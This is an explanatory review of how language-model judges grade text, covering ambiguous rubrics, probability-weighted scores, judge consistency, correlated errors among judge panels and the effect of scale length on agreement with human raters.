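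A pass/fail question has two grades but three possible response sets, since a rater might accept only a pass, only a fail, or either. Forcing raters to choose one grade loses information, because a pass from someone who would accept either grade looks the same as a pass from someone who is sure. Adding a "maybe" option solves this if the instructions limit it to answers that could reasonably get either grade.

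Guerdan and colleagues separate three causes of variation in forced-choice grades:

O = F × E × θ

θ lists how common each response set would be if every rater worked carefully. E adds errors, such as lapses of attention. F turns each response set into a single grade, for example if people who would accept either verdict choose "fail" 80% of the time. O is the resulting distribution of grades, and it is all that an ordinary pass/fail study records. Two graders with the same response set can therefore disagree only because one resolves doubts by passing and the other by failing.

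Forcing raters to pass or fail unclear answers can make a worse judge look better. Suppose 70 of 100 answers have one clear verdict and the other 30 could reasonably pass or fail. When people have to choose, they fail 24 of those 30. One judge gets all the clear answers right but passes all the unclear ones, so it matches people on 76 answers. Another gets 10 clear answers wrong but fails all the unclear ones, so it matches people on 84. A developer who selects by agreement would pick the second judge, even though it made 10 real errors and the first made none.

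The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* reports experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges selected by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than judges selected with response sets.

The middle grade on a longer scale doesn't necessarily mean "maybe". A 3 out of 5 might mean that an answer broke the rule moderately, or that it deserves a 1 on one reading of the rule and a 5 on another. Longer scales also allow many more combinations of grades that a rater could find reasonable. Even if raters can choose only a single grade or a run of consecutive grades, there are 15 possible sets on a five-point scale and 28 on a seven-point scale, so a single grade leaves out more of what the rater thinks.

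### An omission in the Thai bar examination

The Thai study contains a clear case of grading criteria with two defensible readings. The examiners and models graded the same 15 answers, five to each of three questions, using the same official solutions and regulation. Krippendorff's alpha for the examiners was 0.36, but excluding three answers raised it to 0.73. All three reached the right conclusion on one question without citing the section of the law that decided it. The regulation doesn't cover such answers. Examiner A treated the reasoning as unusable and scored them 1, 1 and 2, while examiners B and C gave them between 6 and 8.

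Neither a coarser scale nor half points would resolve A and B's disagreement about the missing citation. On the original scale, they gave the same score to only four of the 15 answers. If 5 or more counted as a pass, they would agree on 12, because merging grades removes their disagreements about degree. They would still disagree on the three contested answers.

Centring would make things worse. A's average over the 15 answers is 1.67 points below B's, mostly because of the three contested answers. Adding 1.67 to all of A's scores would still leave A far below B on those three. On the other twelve, A would go from 0.75 below B to almost a point above. Treating a disagreement about the rules as general strictness therefore creates new disagreement on the other answers.

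Most models scored the three contested answers more like B and C than like A. Of the 26 models, 22 averaged at least 5, three averaged between 3 and 5, and only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to A, with an average of 2.33. A cut-off of 5 is lenient because B and C gave at least 6, but 16 of the 22 models averaged between 6 and 8. The evidence is narrow because all three answers make the same point about one question and only one examiner marked them strictly.

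Three of the models, chosen in advance for closer study, had an alpha of 0.77, about twice the examiners' 0.36. The difference comes mainly from the contested answers, on which all three models stayed closer to B and C than to A, so the higher alpha doesn't make them better graders. A benchmark developer who picks the judge that agrees best with the examiners' average would tend to reject any model that shared A's reading, even if the model applied that reading consistently.

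Graders can also agree about what is in an answer but disagree about how much it matters. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 models compare pairs of answers overall and on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. When two judges preferred different answers overall, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons on average. This average excludes comparisons whose result changed when the answers swapped places, as well as two judges with a strong bias towards one position. Agreement was much lower on some important attributes, such as factual accuracy (64.2%).

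Even so, part of the judges' disagreement came from how they weighed the attributes. When Cao and colleagues left each judge's attribute comparisons unchanged but learned new weights from reference labels, average agreement with other reference labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. Two graders could agree that the tobacco plan is useful and contains one moral remark, but give it different overall grades because the rubric has no rule for combining the two criteria. They would need such a rule more than extra grades.

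### Clearer rubrics and agreement with people

If unclear criteria cause disagreement, clarifying them should reduce it. Han and Kim tested this in October 2026 with five judges from three companies. An editor model split each rubric into smaller criteria, and the judges applied these to a fifth of the material. The editor then rewrote the criteria on which the judges disagreed most, adding examples where suitable ones existed. For comparison, it rewrote an equal number of other criteria in the same way, for a total of 23 in each version across all the datasets. The judges scored the remaining material with six versions of the rubrics, which took 129,770 requests.

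The items came from three datasets that already had human labels: 400 news summaries from SummEval, 1,000 items on medical conversations from HealthBench, and 360 chatbot replies from USR Topical-Chat. The table compares the original rubrics with versions in which the contested criteria were rewritten. Agreement with people is measured as a rank correlation for SummEval and USR, and for HealthBench as a score for matching the physicians' majority verdict.

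| Dataset | Grades | Change in alpha between judges | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 1–5 | +0.069 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench | pass/fail | −0.012 | −0.023 |
| USR Topical-Chat | two, three or five | +0.027 | +0.005 |

On SummEval, rewriting the contested criteria raised alpha among the judges from 0.577 to 0.646 (95% confidence interval for the gain, 0.046 to 0.092). Alpha was 0.074 lower when the editor rewrote other criteria instead, so the choice of criteria mattered. But the judges' agreement with three experts did not detectably improve (interval for the change, −0.037 to 0.021), so any gain was likely small. On all three datasets, rewriting other criteria gave slightly better agreement with people than rewriting the contested ones, though these differences could be due to chance.

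None of the changes on the other two datasets met the researchers' criteria for an effect. On HealthBench, the editor rewrote only five of the 34 criteria, and those five applied to 15% of the test items, so the lack of a gain in alpha there doesn't show that clarification fails on pass/fail scales.

The SummEval result makes sense if the experts and the editor resolved ambiguities differently. The editor never saw the human labels, so it could give the judges a shared reading of a criterion that differed from the experts' reading. The judges agreed more with each other under the clarified rubric, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 changed their own SummEval scores between repeats more often. Two smaller models from other companies changed theirs less often.

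Agreement alone therefore can't show that a rubric or a scale is right. A coarser scale, for example, can raise agreement by giving the same grade to answers that the developer needs to tell apart. The developer can check for this by writing answers that break the rule to different degrees, such as the same plan with no moral remarks, one remark and a full page of them, and seeing whether they get different grades.

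## How a language model produces a score

A person who grades the same answer twice may remember the first grade, or be more tired the second time. A language-model judge normally starts each call with only the prompt, the rule and the answer. Its grade can still vary between calls because a model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and usually more than one token could come next. Developers can partly observe this source of noise, unlike a person's passing moods.

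### From probabilities to a grade

Before producing each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. When the next token is the score, most of the probability falls on the numbers on the scale. The software then either takes the most likely token or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities.

Suppose a judge grades two tobacco plans, X and Y, from 1 to 5, and assigns these probabilities:

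| Plan | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Likeliest grade | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 45% | 55% | 4 | 3.55 |
| Y | 10% | 90% | 4 | 3.90 |

Taking the most likely grade gives both plans a 4. The weighted mean multiplies each grade by its probability and adds the results, so X gets 3 × 0.45 + 4 × 0.55 = 3.55. Because the mean can fall anywhere between the five grades offered in the prompt, it can show differences smaller than one grade. Drawing one grade at random for each plan loses most of that information. The plans tie 54% of the time, Y scores higher 40.5% of the time, and X scores higher 5.5% of the time.

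A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5, the probability of a 4 becomes 60% for X and 99% for Y, and at 2 it becomes 53% for X and 75% for Y. At 0, the software always takes the most likely token, so X gets a 4 on every run, as it would if the probability of a 4 were 95% instead of 55%. A low temperature therefore makes a judge's grades more repeatable without changing the probabilities the model computed before the adjustment.

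Many judges write out their reasoning before the grade, and the grade's probabilities then depend on that reasoning. If the judge has described the stray sentence in plan X as a passing remark, a 4 may be almost certain, but if it has described the sentence as an unrequested lecture, a 3 may be almost certain. The judge's uncertainty is then about which reasoning to write, and the grade's probabilities no longer show it. The developer can recover it only by running the whole evaluation several times and averaging the grades. If 45% of the runs for X ended in a 3, and 10% of those for Y did, the developer would need about eleven runs per plan for the expected difference of 0.35 to reach twice its standard error.

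Researchers found in 2025 that written reasoning can collapse the spread of a judge's grades, often with worse results. They also found that taking the mean of the grade distribution consistently worked better than taking the most likely grade.

### Using the whole distribution

The weighted mean became well known through G-Eval, a method for grading generated text that Yang Liu and colleagues published in 2023. GPT-4 did not return token probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues estimated the probabilities by having it grade each text twenty times.

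Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, used the idea to reduce conflicts between a judge's scores and its own pairwise comparisons. A conflict arises if the judge scores X above Y but picks Y in a side-by-side comparison, or if it scores them equally but picks a winner, as could easily happen with the two tobacco plans. TrustJudge has the judge grade on a finer scale, rescales the probabilities of the possible grades to add up to 1, takes the weighted mean of the grades and converts it back to the original scale. Their implementation of G-Eval skips the rescaling, so any probability on tokens that aren't grades lowers the score.

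The table shows the share of pairs with a conflict:

| Judge | Plain 1–5 score | G-Eval | TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.65% | 29.50% | 29.15% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.32% | 15.77% | 14.89% |
| GPT-4o | 27.95% | 23.18% | 22.60% |

Most of the improvement came from using the probabilities at all, since G-Eval achieved nearly as much as TrustJudge. The improvement didn't require the finer scale either, since normalised probabilities alone reduced conflicts to 17.08% for the larger Llama model and 25.50% for GPT-4o on the original five-point scale.

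Some of this reduction is automatic. Weighted means rarely tie, and even breaking ties at random would agree with the comparison half the time. The scores also didn't become clearly more accurate. On the five-point scale, TrustJudge's score was closer than the plain score to a human-checked reference score in 51.77% of cases for the larger Llama model, 50.31% for GPT-4o and 45.41% for the smallest model. This test may be a little unfair to weighted means, because a plain 4 can match a reference score of 4 exactly and a mean of 3.9 can't. Still, the results are stronger evidence of better consistency than of better accuracy.

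Ties are common enough to make the probabilities useful. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) compared judges' scores with GPT-4's preferences between pairs of answers. On a 1–5 scale, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored the preferred answer strictly higher in 50.1% of pairs, and at least as high in 92.6%. It therefore gave both answers the same score in 42.5% of pairs, and in those pairs the score alone doesn't show which answer is better.

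The same method works for pass/fail grades. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses this score for a yes/no verdict:

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

Each P adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that express that verdict. If a judge gives "yes" a probability of 60% for one answer and 95% for another, both pass, but a developer can use the probabilities to rank them or send the first to a person for checking. A developer who keeps only the printed verdict loses most of this ranking information.

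The probabilities don't necessarily match how often people would give each grade. A 45% chance of a 3 for plan X doesn't mean that 45 of 100 people would grade it 3, because the model may be badly calibrated. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) addresses this by training judges to produce grade distributions closer to the spread of human grades.

Developers also can't always get the probabilities. Some services return only text, and *Auditing the Judge* examines a commercial one that returns the probabilities of only the 20 most likely tokens. Twenty is enough for a five-point scale but could leave out most of the 101 grades on a 0–100 scale. Some models also write 85 as two tokens, an 8 and a 5, so the probability of the first token covers 8 and every grade from 80 to 89. When the probabilities are missing, or when the model's reasoning has already determined the grade, developers usually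 sample the grade repeatedly instead.

### Fine scales used coarsely

A judge can also use only a few of the many grades on a scale. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara found in 2024 that the judges of the time tended to give round numbers on a 100-point scale.

Newer models also favour particular numbers. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini graded 2,284 of its own answers on several scales. On a 0–5 scale, it gave 78.9% of them the top grade, which isn't necessarily a fault, since many of the answers were correct. But on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, its most common score was 7.0 (58.5% of answers), not the maximum. That converts to 80 on a 0–100 scale, so the same answers appeared worse than they had on the 0–5 scale. On a scale from 3.7 to 4.7, the most common score was 4.6, so the pattern isn't simply a preference for whole numbers.

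Few developers would choose such scales, but language models also favor round numbers when they give ordinary percentages. *One Size Fits None* (2026) examined investment advice from language models and found that 89–97% of the percentages recommended by the GPT-5.4 family were multiples of 5. The share would be about 20% if the models used all whole numbers equally. It fell to 63–69% when the models had to search the web first. This is weaker evidence about grading, because investors also like round percentages, but it suggests that current models still tend to round without being asked.

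*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested twelve judges on Brazilian school essays, scored from 0 to 200 in multiples of 40. The judges sometimes returned scores that weren't on the scale, such as 100, which Sunkavalli had to move to a permitted grade.

Rounding to multiples of 5 would lose little information by itself, since it leaves 21 grades on a 0–100 scale and, by the earlier rounding formula, adds a variance of only about 2. Much more information is lost when most answers fall on one or two grades. Weighted means help if the probability is spread over several favoured numbers. For example, a judge that puts 60% on 80 and 40% on 90 gets a mean of 84, a score it might never print. If it puts 99% on 80, the weighted mean recovers little extra information.

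A developer could also try to measure a model's bias toward certain numbers and subtract it. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) does this by asking the model, in many wordings, for a random whole number between the ends of the scale. It treats the resulting probabilities as the model's built-in bias toward each number.

But the numbers a model picks most often when asked for a random number may not be the grades it gives too often. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) found that models trained to follow instructions avoid round numbers when they pick a number from a range, while their base models don't. A correction based on such picks could therefore worsen a bias towards round grades. A second version of the debiasing method puts the grading task before the request for a random number, so the picks might better reflect the model's bias when grading.

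### How well judges repeat themselves

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* sampled ten grades per item from each judge and measured how often they matched the judge's most common grade for that item. Even the most stable judges matched it only 70–80% of the time, so a developer who runs one of them once per item can expect at least a fifth of the grades to differ from the judge's most common ones.

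Averaging several grades removes some of this noise. In *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators*, Lee, Hong and Thorne (2024) had five older models grade answers for harmlessness, helpfulness, factuality and conciseness. They compared single grades with the average of five grades drawn at temperature 1. Averaging raised the correlation with GPT-4's grades in 19 of 20 cases and left the other unchanged. For harmlessness, the correlation rose from 0.42 to 0.52 for Llama-2 and from 0.44 to 0.51 for GPT-3.5. An increase would be expected because random variation lowers a correlation with anything, though agreement with GPT-4 isn't the same as accuracy.

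In the same experiment, most of the models were more consistent across repeated ratings on numerical scales than with yes/no answers or verbal labels such as "strongly agree". The measure of consistency was Krippendorff's alpha. When calculated with squared distances, alpha tends to be higher on longer scales, as does quadratically weighted kappa, so some of the gap may come from the statistic.

Drawing several grades from the same prompt doesn't test whether a judge would react to a trivial change in the wording. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested seven judges at temperature 0 with four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. They analysed the grades with a model from educational testing:

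P(grade ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (q − t(k))))

Here q is the item's quality, t(k) is the quality at which the judge is equally likely to give a grade below k as a grade of k or higher, and a is how sharply the judge separates items around that point. Each of the four versions of the prompt has its own a and thresholds, but an item's q is the same in all of them, so the model can separate differences between items from the effects of the prompt's wording.

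Choi and colleagues report marginal reliability and prompt variation for each judge and criterion. Marginal reliability is the share of variation in estimated quality that isn't estimation error. Prompt variation measures how much the spread of quality among items with the same grade changes between versions of the prompt. Choi and colleagues accept prompt variation of up to 0.1.

A judge can have high reliability and still have high prompt variation. When GPT-4o-mini graded whether news summaries were consistent with their sources, its reliability was 0.88 but its prompt variation was 0.92. No judge met the standards for both measures on every criterion. In a test on chatbot replies, asking for written reasoning as well as giving detailed instructions reduced prompt variation for Llama 4 Maverick on four of five criteria but increased it for GPT-4o-mini on all five.

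Marginal reliability also depends on the number of grades, so a judge with a low figure on a yes/no criterion isn't necessarily erratic. All seven judges had a reliability between 0.34 and 0.53 on whether a chatbot's reply was understandable, which they graded yes or no. A yes/no grade gives little information about how good each reply is, even if the judge is perfectly consistent. If quality is normally distributed, a judge that always passes the better half has a reliability of 2/π, or 0.64, and one that always passes the best 90% has only 0.34. This calculation only roughly matches the fitted model, since reliability reached 0.70 to 0.73 on another yes/no criterion.

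### Repeatable judges can still be wrong

Choi and colleagues also had the judges grade generated and edited images. Reliability was high, between 0.80 and 0.96, but the correlation between the judges' scores and people's scores was close to zero, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 for text. The judges apparently weren't measuring what people meant by image quality.

Sunkavalli's audit separates repeatability from accuracy more directly. At a temperature of 0.7, one or two calls were enough for a judge's scores to reach a dependability of 0.80, meaning about 80% of the variation would recur in a rerun. Further calls made the scores more stable but couldn't change how strict a judge was. On the Brazilian essays, the judges' average scores differed by up to 219 points on a scale from 0 to 1,000, although each judge's scores correlated about equally well with human scores (0.47 to 0.56).

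Even if a judge gives repeatable scores within one week, its scores may change after an update. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, each pair from the same company, and strictness changed in all five, by as much as 133 points. Comparing a judge's scores with human grades on a sample of essays helped more than running the judge repeatedly. In the worst case, this reduced the share of essays that the judge wrongly failed from 56% to 10%, though judges still disagreed about particular essays.

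### Errors that judges share

Averaging scores from several different models should cancel out some of their individual errors. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts a large gain in reliability, but it assumes the errors are independent. Models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, which averaging doesn't remove.

If k judges have equally large errors that correlate at c, the variance of their average error is (1 + (k − 1)c)/k times that of one judge. The panel is therefore worth this many independent judges:

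effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families as judges. The judges read pairs of sentences and said whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation (c) of 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 1/0.39, or about 2.6, independent judges.

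Here is what a correlation of 0.39 would do to the reliability of an average score if 40% of the variation in each judge's scores came from real differences and 60% from error:

| Judges | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.63 |

Agreement between the judges would hide the problem. Their shared errors look like real differences between the items, so their scores would correlate at 0.63. A developer who took 0.63 as the reliability of one judge would calculate 0.90 for five judges with the Spearman-Brown formula, when the correct figure is 0.57.

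In Kohli's experiment, the majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. A simulation that allowed for some items being harder than others predicted that the majority vote would be right on about 94% if the judges' errors were independent. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, and even when they were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

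Some of these "errors" may be defensible answers. Kohli chose a third of the items because people disagreed strongly about them, so the majority was sometimes narrow. If every model takes the minority's reading of an ambiguous sentence, the calculation counts nine errors. Those errors still matter to a developer who wants to predict what most people would say, but they don't show that every model misread the sentence.

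Other panels have the same problem to different degrees. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges with openly available weights were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and that differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel to check product labels in online shops, found that 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a model from another family helped more than adding a prompt. Unlike Kohli's panel, this one outperformed each of its members, so panels can be useful even when their judges are far from independent.

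## Experiments that change the scale given to a language-model judge

To try a judge on a new scale, a developer only has to edit the prompt and run it again on the same texts. Several researchers did this in 2026, but few also had people switch between scales. Li and colleagues did both, and concluded that models agree best with people on a 0–5 scale.

### Twelve people and six models on three ranges

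Li and colleagues took 25 items from each of six benchmarks. The tasks were to judge how similar two sentences are (STS-B), how toxic a text is (ToxiGen), how sound a moral choice is (MoralChoice), how truthful an answer is (TruthfulQA), how good a chatbot's answer is (MT-Bench) and how good a news summary is (SummEval). Twelve graduate students scored all 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, in sessions about a week or more apart. Six models scored the same items at a temperature of 1 and without extended reasoning: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral 7B.

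For each item, the researchers averaged the people's scores and the models' scores separately. They then calculated the absolute-agreement ICC and the typical gap between the two sets of averages.

| Scale | ICC between people and models | Average gap, as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

Raters could use fractions on every scale, so these figures don't show that fewer grades are better. They also don't show that a narrower range is better, since 0–100 did better than 0–10.

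Li and colleagues give no confidence intervals. A rough calculation from the number of items gives an interval of 0.80 to 0.89 for the 0.853. Differences between scales are more certain than that interval suggests because every scale was used on the same items, so the lead of 0.048 over the 0–10 scale may be real. The lead of 0.013 over the 0–100 scale is too small to mean much.

The best scale also varied between tasks. Judges agreed best with people on the 0–5 scale in four of the six tasks, on 0–100 in sentence similarity, and on 0–10 in MT-Bench (0.570, compared with 0.517 on 0–5 and 0.470 on 0–100). But each task had only 25 items, and the interval around 0.517 runs from about 0.17 to 0.75, so the MT-Bench result is not good evidence for 0–10 either. Among the individual models, three agreed best with people on 0–5, two on 0–100, and Llama did equally well on both.

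The order of the scales was not very stable when the researchers repeated the test for Llama and Gemini at four temperatures, although they describe it as relatively stable. Gemini's ICC on 0–100 rose from 0.704 at a temperature of 0.7 to 0.784 at 1, a change six times as large as the overall lead of 0–5 over 0–100. In three of the eight combinations of model and temperature, the weakest scale was 0–100 instead of 0–10.

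The poor result for 0–10 seems to come more from the people than from the models. The panel of six men had an ICC of 0.904 on 0–5, 0.836 on 0–10 and 0.898 on 0–100, while the panel of six women stayed between 0.920 and 0.933. With only six men, one or two careless sessions could have caused the drop on 0–10. The models' panel was slightly more reliable on 0–10 than on the other two scales.

### One person compared with one model

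On SummEval with the 0–5 scale, the people's panel had an ICC of 0.930 and the models' panel only 0.573. This comparison favours the people, because their panel had twice as many members. Solving the Spearman-Brown formula for a single rater removes the advantage:

r = R / (k − (k − 1)R)

For these particular ICCs the conversion is exact, since the same mean squares go into both the panel figure and the single-rater figure. It gives these single-rater reliabilities:

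| Task | People, 0–5 | People, 0–10 | People, 0–100 | Models, 0–5 | Models, 0–10 | Models, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| ToxiGen | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| MoralChoice | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| MT-Bench | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
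| SummEval | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| All items | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

Over all items, one model was more reliable than one person. On summaries, it was much less reliable (0.18 against 0.53 on the 0–5 scale). Panel size explains little of that gap, since even a panel of six people would have had an ICC of 0.87. The overall figures overstate both groups' reliability because some tasks typically get higher scores than others, so raters who only recognised which task an item came from would already agree to some extent.

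The models' reliability depended far more on the task than on the range of the scale. On any one task it changed by at most about 0.06 between scales, but it differed by more than 0.6 between summaries and sentence similarity. People's reliability changed more between scales, rising on SummEval and falling on MT-Bench as the range widened. With 25 items per task, both trends could be due to chance.

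Over all items, the models agreed most with people on the 0–5 scale, but they agreed with each other slightly less on it than on the other scales. The difference is tiny, but it shows that the scale on which judges agree most with each other need not be the one on which they agree most with people.

A low ICC also doesn't necessarily mean large errors. On the 0–5 scale, the average gap between human and model scores was 10% of the range for summaries and 13% for toxicity, yet the ICC was much lower for summaries (0.58 against 0.86). Scores for summaries varied less, so errors of a similar size were larger relative to the real differences between them.

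Some disagreements between the models and the human raters had nothing to do with the scale. For one TruthfulQA item, the question was who wrote the line "You cannot find peace by avoiding life", and the answer to be graded was the novelist Michael Cunningham. All the models gave this answer 0 out of 5, while the human raters gave it an average of 3.07. Many of the raters were probably unsure who wrote the line, and a different scale would not have resolved that.

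### The same judge on different ranges

Li and colleagues also had each model score the full benchmarks, 5,497 items in all, on the three scales. After converting the scores to a common range, they calculated how well each model agreed with itself. Averaged over the six models, the ICC between 0–5 and 0–100 was:

| Task | ICC between 0–5 and 0–100 |
|---|---|
| MoralChoice | 0.953 |
| ToxiGen | 0.946 |
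| STS-B | 0.938 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.826 |
| SummEval | 0.770 |
| MT-Bench | 0.752 |

They take the low figures for summaries and chatbot answers as a sign that the scale can change how a model applies a rubric. But no model scored the items twice on the same scale. At a temperature of 1, a judge's scores vary from run to run, so some of the mismatch would have appeared without any change of scale. On MT-Bench, scores on 0–5 agreed no better with those on 0–10 (0.726) than with those on 0–100, which also suggests that the range was not the main cause. Models varied widely around the average. On MT-Bench, the ICC over all three scales was 0.868 for Llama and 0.479 for Mistral, the smallest model.

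A change of range can also shift a judge's average score. *Same Judgement, Different Scores*, which had GPT-5-mini grade its own answers on odd ranges such as 6.2 to 7.2, also tested an ordinary 0–10 scale. Switching from 0–5 to 0–10 changed the average score on six benchmarks by between +0.3 and −4.1 points out of 100. These changes are small, but two models a few points apart could swap ranks if a developer graded each on a different scale.

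The numbers used as labels can matter even when their count stays the same. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared judges, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, with human ratings of sentiment and toxicity. It used four scales: 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100. For toxicity, the judges' average differed from people's by more than 0.2 points (on the 1–7 scale) in 73% of the setups that used −3 to 3, compared with 20% for 0 to 100 and 13% for 0 to 1. The −3 to 3 and 1 to 7 scales both have seven whole numbers, so the number of grades can't explain the bias. One possible reason is that 0 looks like the natural score for a harmless text, although it is the middle grade on the −3 to 3 scale. None of these three scales caused such a bias for sentiment, where 0 naturally means neutral.

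### From five grades to ten

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots misuse what they remember about a user, for example by bringing up a private matter in an unrelated conversation. To choose a scale for their judge, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.5-Air and Grok-4-Fast grade 30 samples on rubrics with 5 to 10 points.

The table compares their results with a simple prediction. The prediction assumes that the judges' impressions are spread evenly over the scale, with just enough normally distributed noise that all three judges match on 40% of samples when there are five grades, and that these impressions stay the same as the number of grades rises.

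| Points | Exact agreement | Predicted | Normalised spread between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40.0% | 40% | 0.073 |
| 6 | 34.5% | 32% | 0.095 |
| 7 | 33.3% | 26% | 0.080 |
| 8 | 10.0% | 21% | 0.113 |
| 9 | 6.7% | 17% | 0.096 |
| 10 | 13.3% | 14% | 0.088 |

When the scale went from five points to ten, exact agreement between the judges fell by two thirds, about as much as it would have if their impressions had not changed. The spread between their scores, adjusted for the length of the scale, grew by only a fifth. Most of the lost agreement therefore came from existing differences that the five-point scale had rounded to the same grade and the ten-point scale recorded as neighbouring grades.

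The results for eight and nine points are worse than predicted, and the spread peaks at eight. This might be because those scales are harder for the judges to use, but it might also be due to chance or to poorly worded descriptions of some grades. Thirty samples are too few to tell. The 40% at five points is 12 samples, with a 95% confidence interval of 25% to 58%, and the 13% at ten points is four samples, with an interval of 5% to 30%. The drop between five and ten points is probably real, but the difference between five and seven is only two samples.

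Pulipaka and colleagues chose five points because that scale did best on every measure they used. Five was also the shortest scale they tested, and exact agreement is easier to reach on a short scale even when a longer one is no worse. On this evidence, five points is a reasonable choice but not clearly better than seven.

Choi and colleagues had seven judges grade chatbot replies for naturalness, coherence and engagingness on three-, five- and seven-point scales. The judges' marginal reliability averaged 0.80 on the three-point scale and 0.93 on both the five- and seven-point scales.

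Rounding can explain most of this pattern. If quality is normally distributed, the best division into three grades preserves 81% of the variation, five grades preserve 92% and seven preserve 96%. The judges' reliability rose about as much from three grades to five as rounding predicts, but on average it barely rose from five to seven. For naturalness, Llama 4 Maverick's reliability fell from 0.94 to 0.81. The judges may have left some of the seven grades unused or applied them less consistently. The experiment measured only the judges' consistency, so it doesn't show whether five points brought their ratings closer to people's than three did.

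A judge that reports a probability-weighted mean has even less to gain from two extra points, because its scores can already fall between points. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five-point and seven-point scales for such scores, using DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini together on 1,000 HealthBench items. The seven-point scale did slightly worse.

### Newer judges on two, four, seven and ten points

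*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (Arbabi and Kerschbaum, 2026) looked for signs that a model's answers serve its provider's interests, such as evasive answers from DeepSeek-R1 about the Chinese government. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite graded answers from eight models on scales with 2, 4, 7 and 10 points. The table gives the quadratically weighted kappa between the two judges.

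| Topic | 4 points | 7 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.387 | 0.580 | 0.845 |
| United States | 0.365 | 0.575 | 0.489 |
| Meta | 0.556 | 0.760 | 0.838 |

Quadratically weighted kappa tends to rise with the number of grades even if the judges' impressions don't change. But in the earlier model of normally distributed impressions, going from four grades to ten adds only about 0.1, while kappa for the China topics rose by 0.46. The wording probably explains much of the rest, since each scale had its own verbal descriptions. The four-point scale also had no middle grade, so the judges had to choose a side for answers that were neither clearly open nor clearly evasive. Adding grades did not always raise kappa, which fell between seven points and ten on the US topics.

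For the two-point scale, Arbabi and Kerschbaum report exact agreement, at 89% to 92%, instead of kappa. These figures are consistent with anything from strong agreement to none beyond chance, even though they look much better than those for the longer scales. On the US topics, for example, exact agreement was 88.7%, the same figure two judges would reach if each flagged a random 6% of answers.

The audit's conclusions were the same on every scale. With both judges, DeepSeek-R1 stood out from the other models on questions about China but not on those about the United States, and Meta's chatbot stood out on questions about Meta. Each conclusion rests on 50 or 100 questions and a large difference between models, so disagreements over single answers mostly cancel out. Two grades were enough to reach these conclusions about models, but they may not be enough to judge a single answer.

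### Two grades made from three

Exact agreement and similar measures can also improve when researchers merge grades after the judging. In *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems that write long research reports. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and nine experts judged whether each report met a list of criteria. The judges could answer "satisfied", "partially satisfied" or "not satisfied". The researchers then created a two-grade version by counting "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied".

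They measured agreement with macro F1. For each verdict, precision is the share of the judge's uses of that verdict that the experts shared, and recall is the share of the experts' uses that the judge matched. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for each verdict, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. It ranged from 0.72 to 0.76 with two grades and from 0.53 to 0.57 with three. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell good reports from bad ones.

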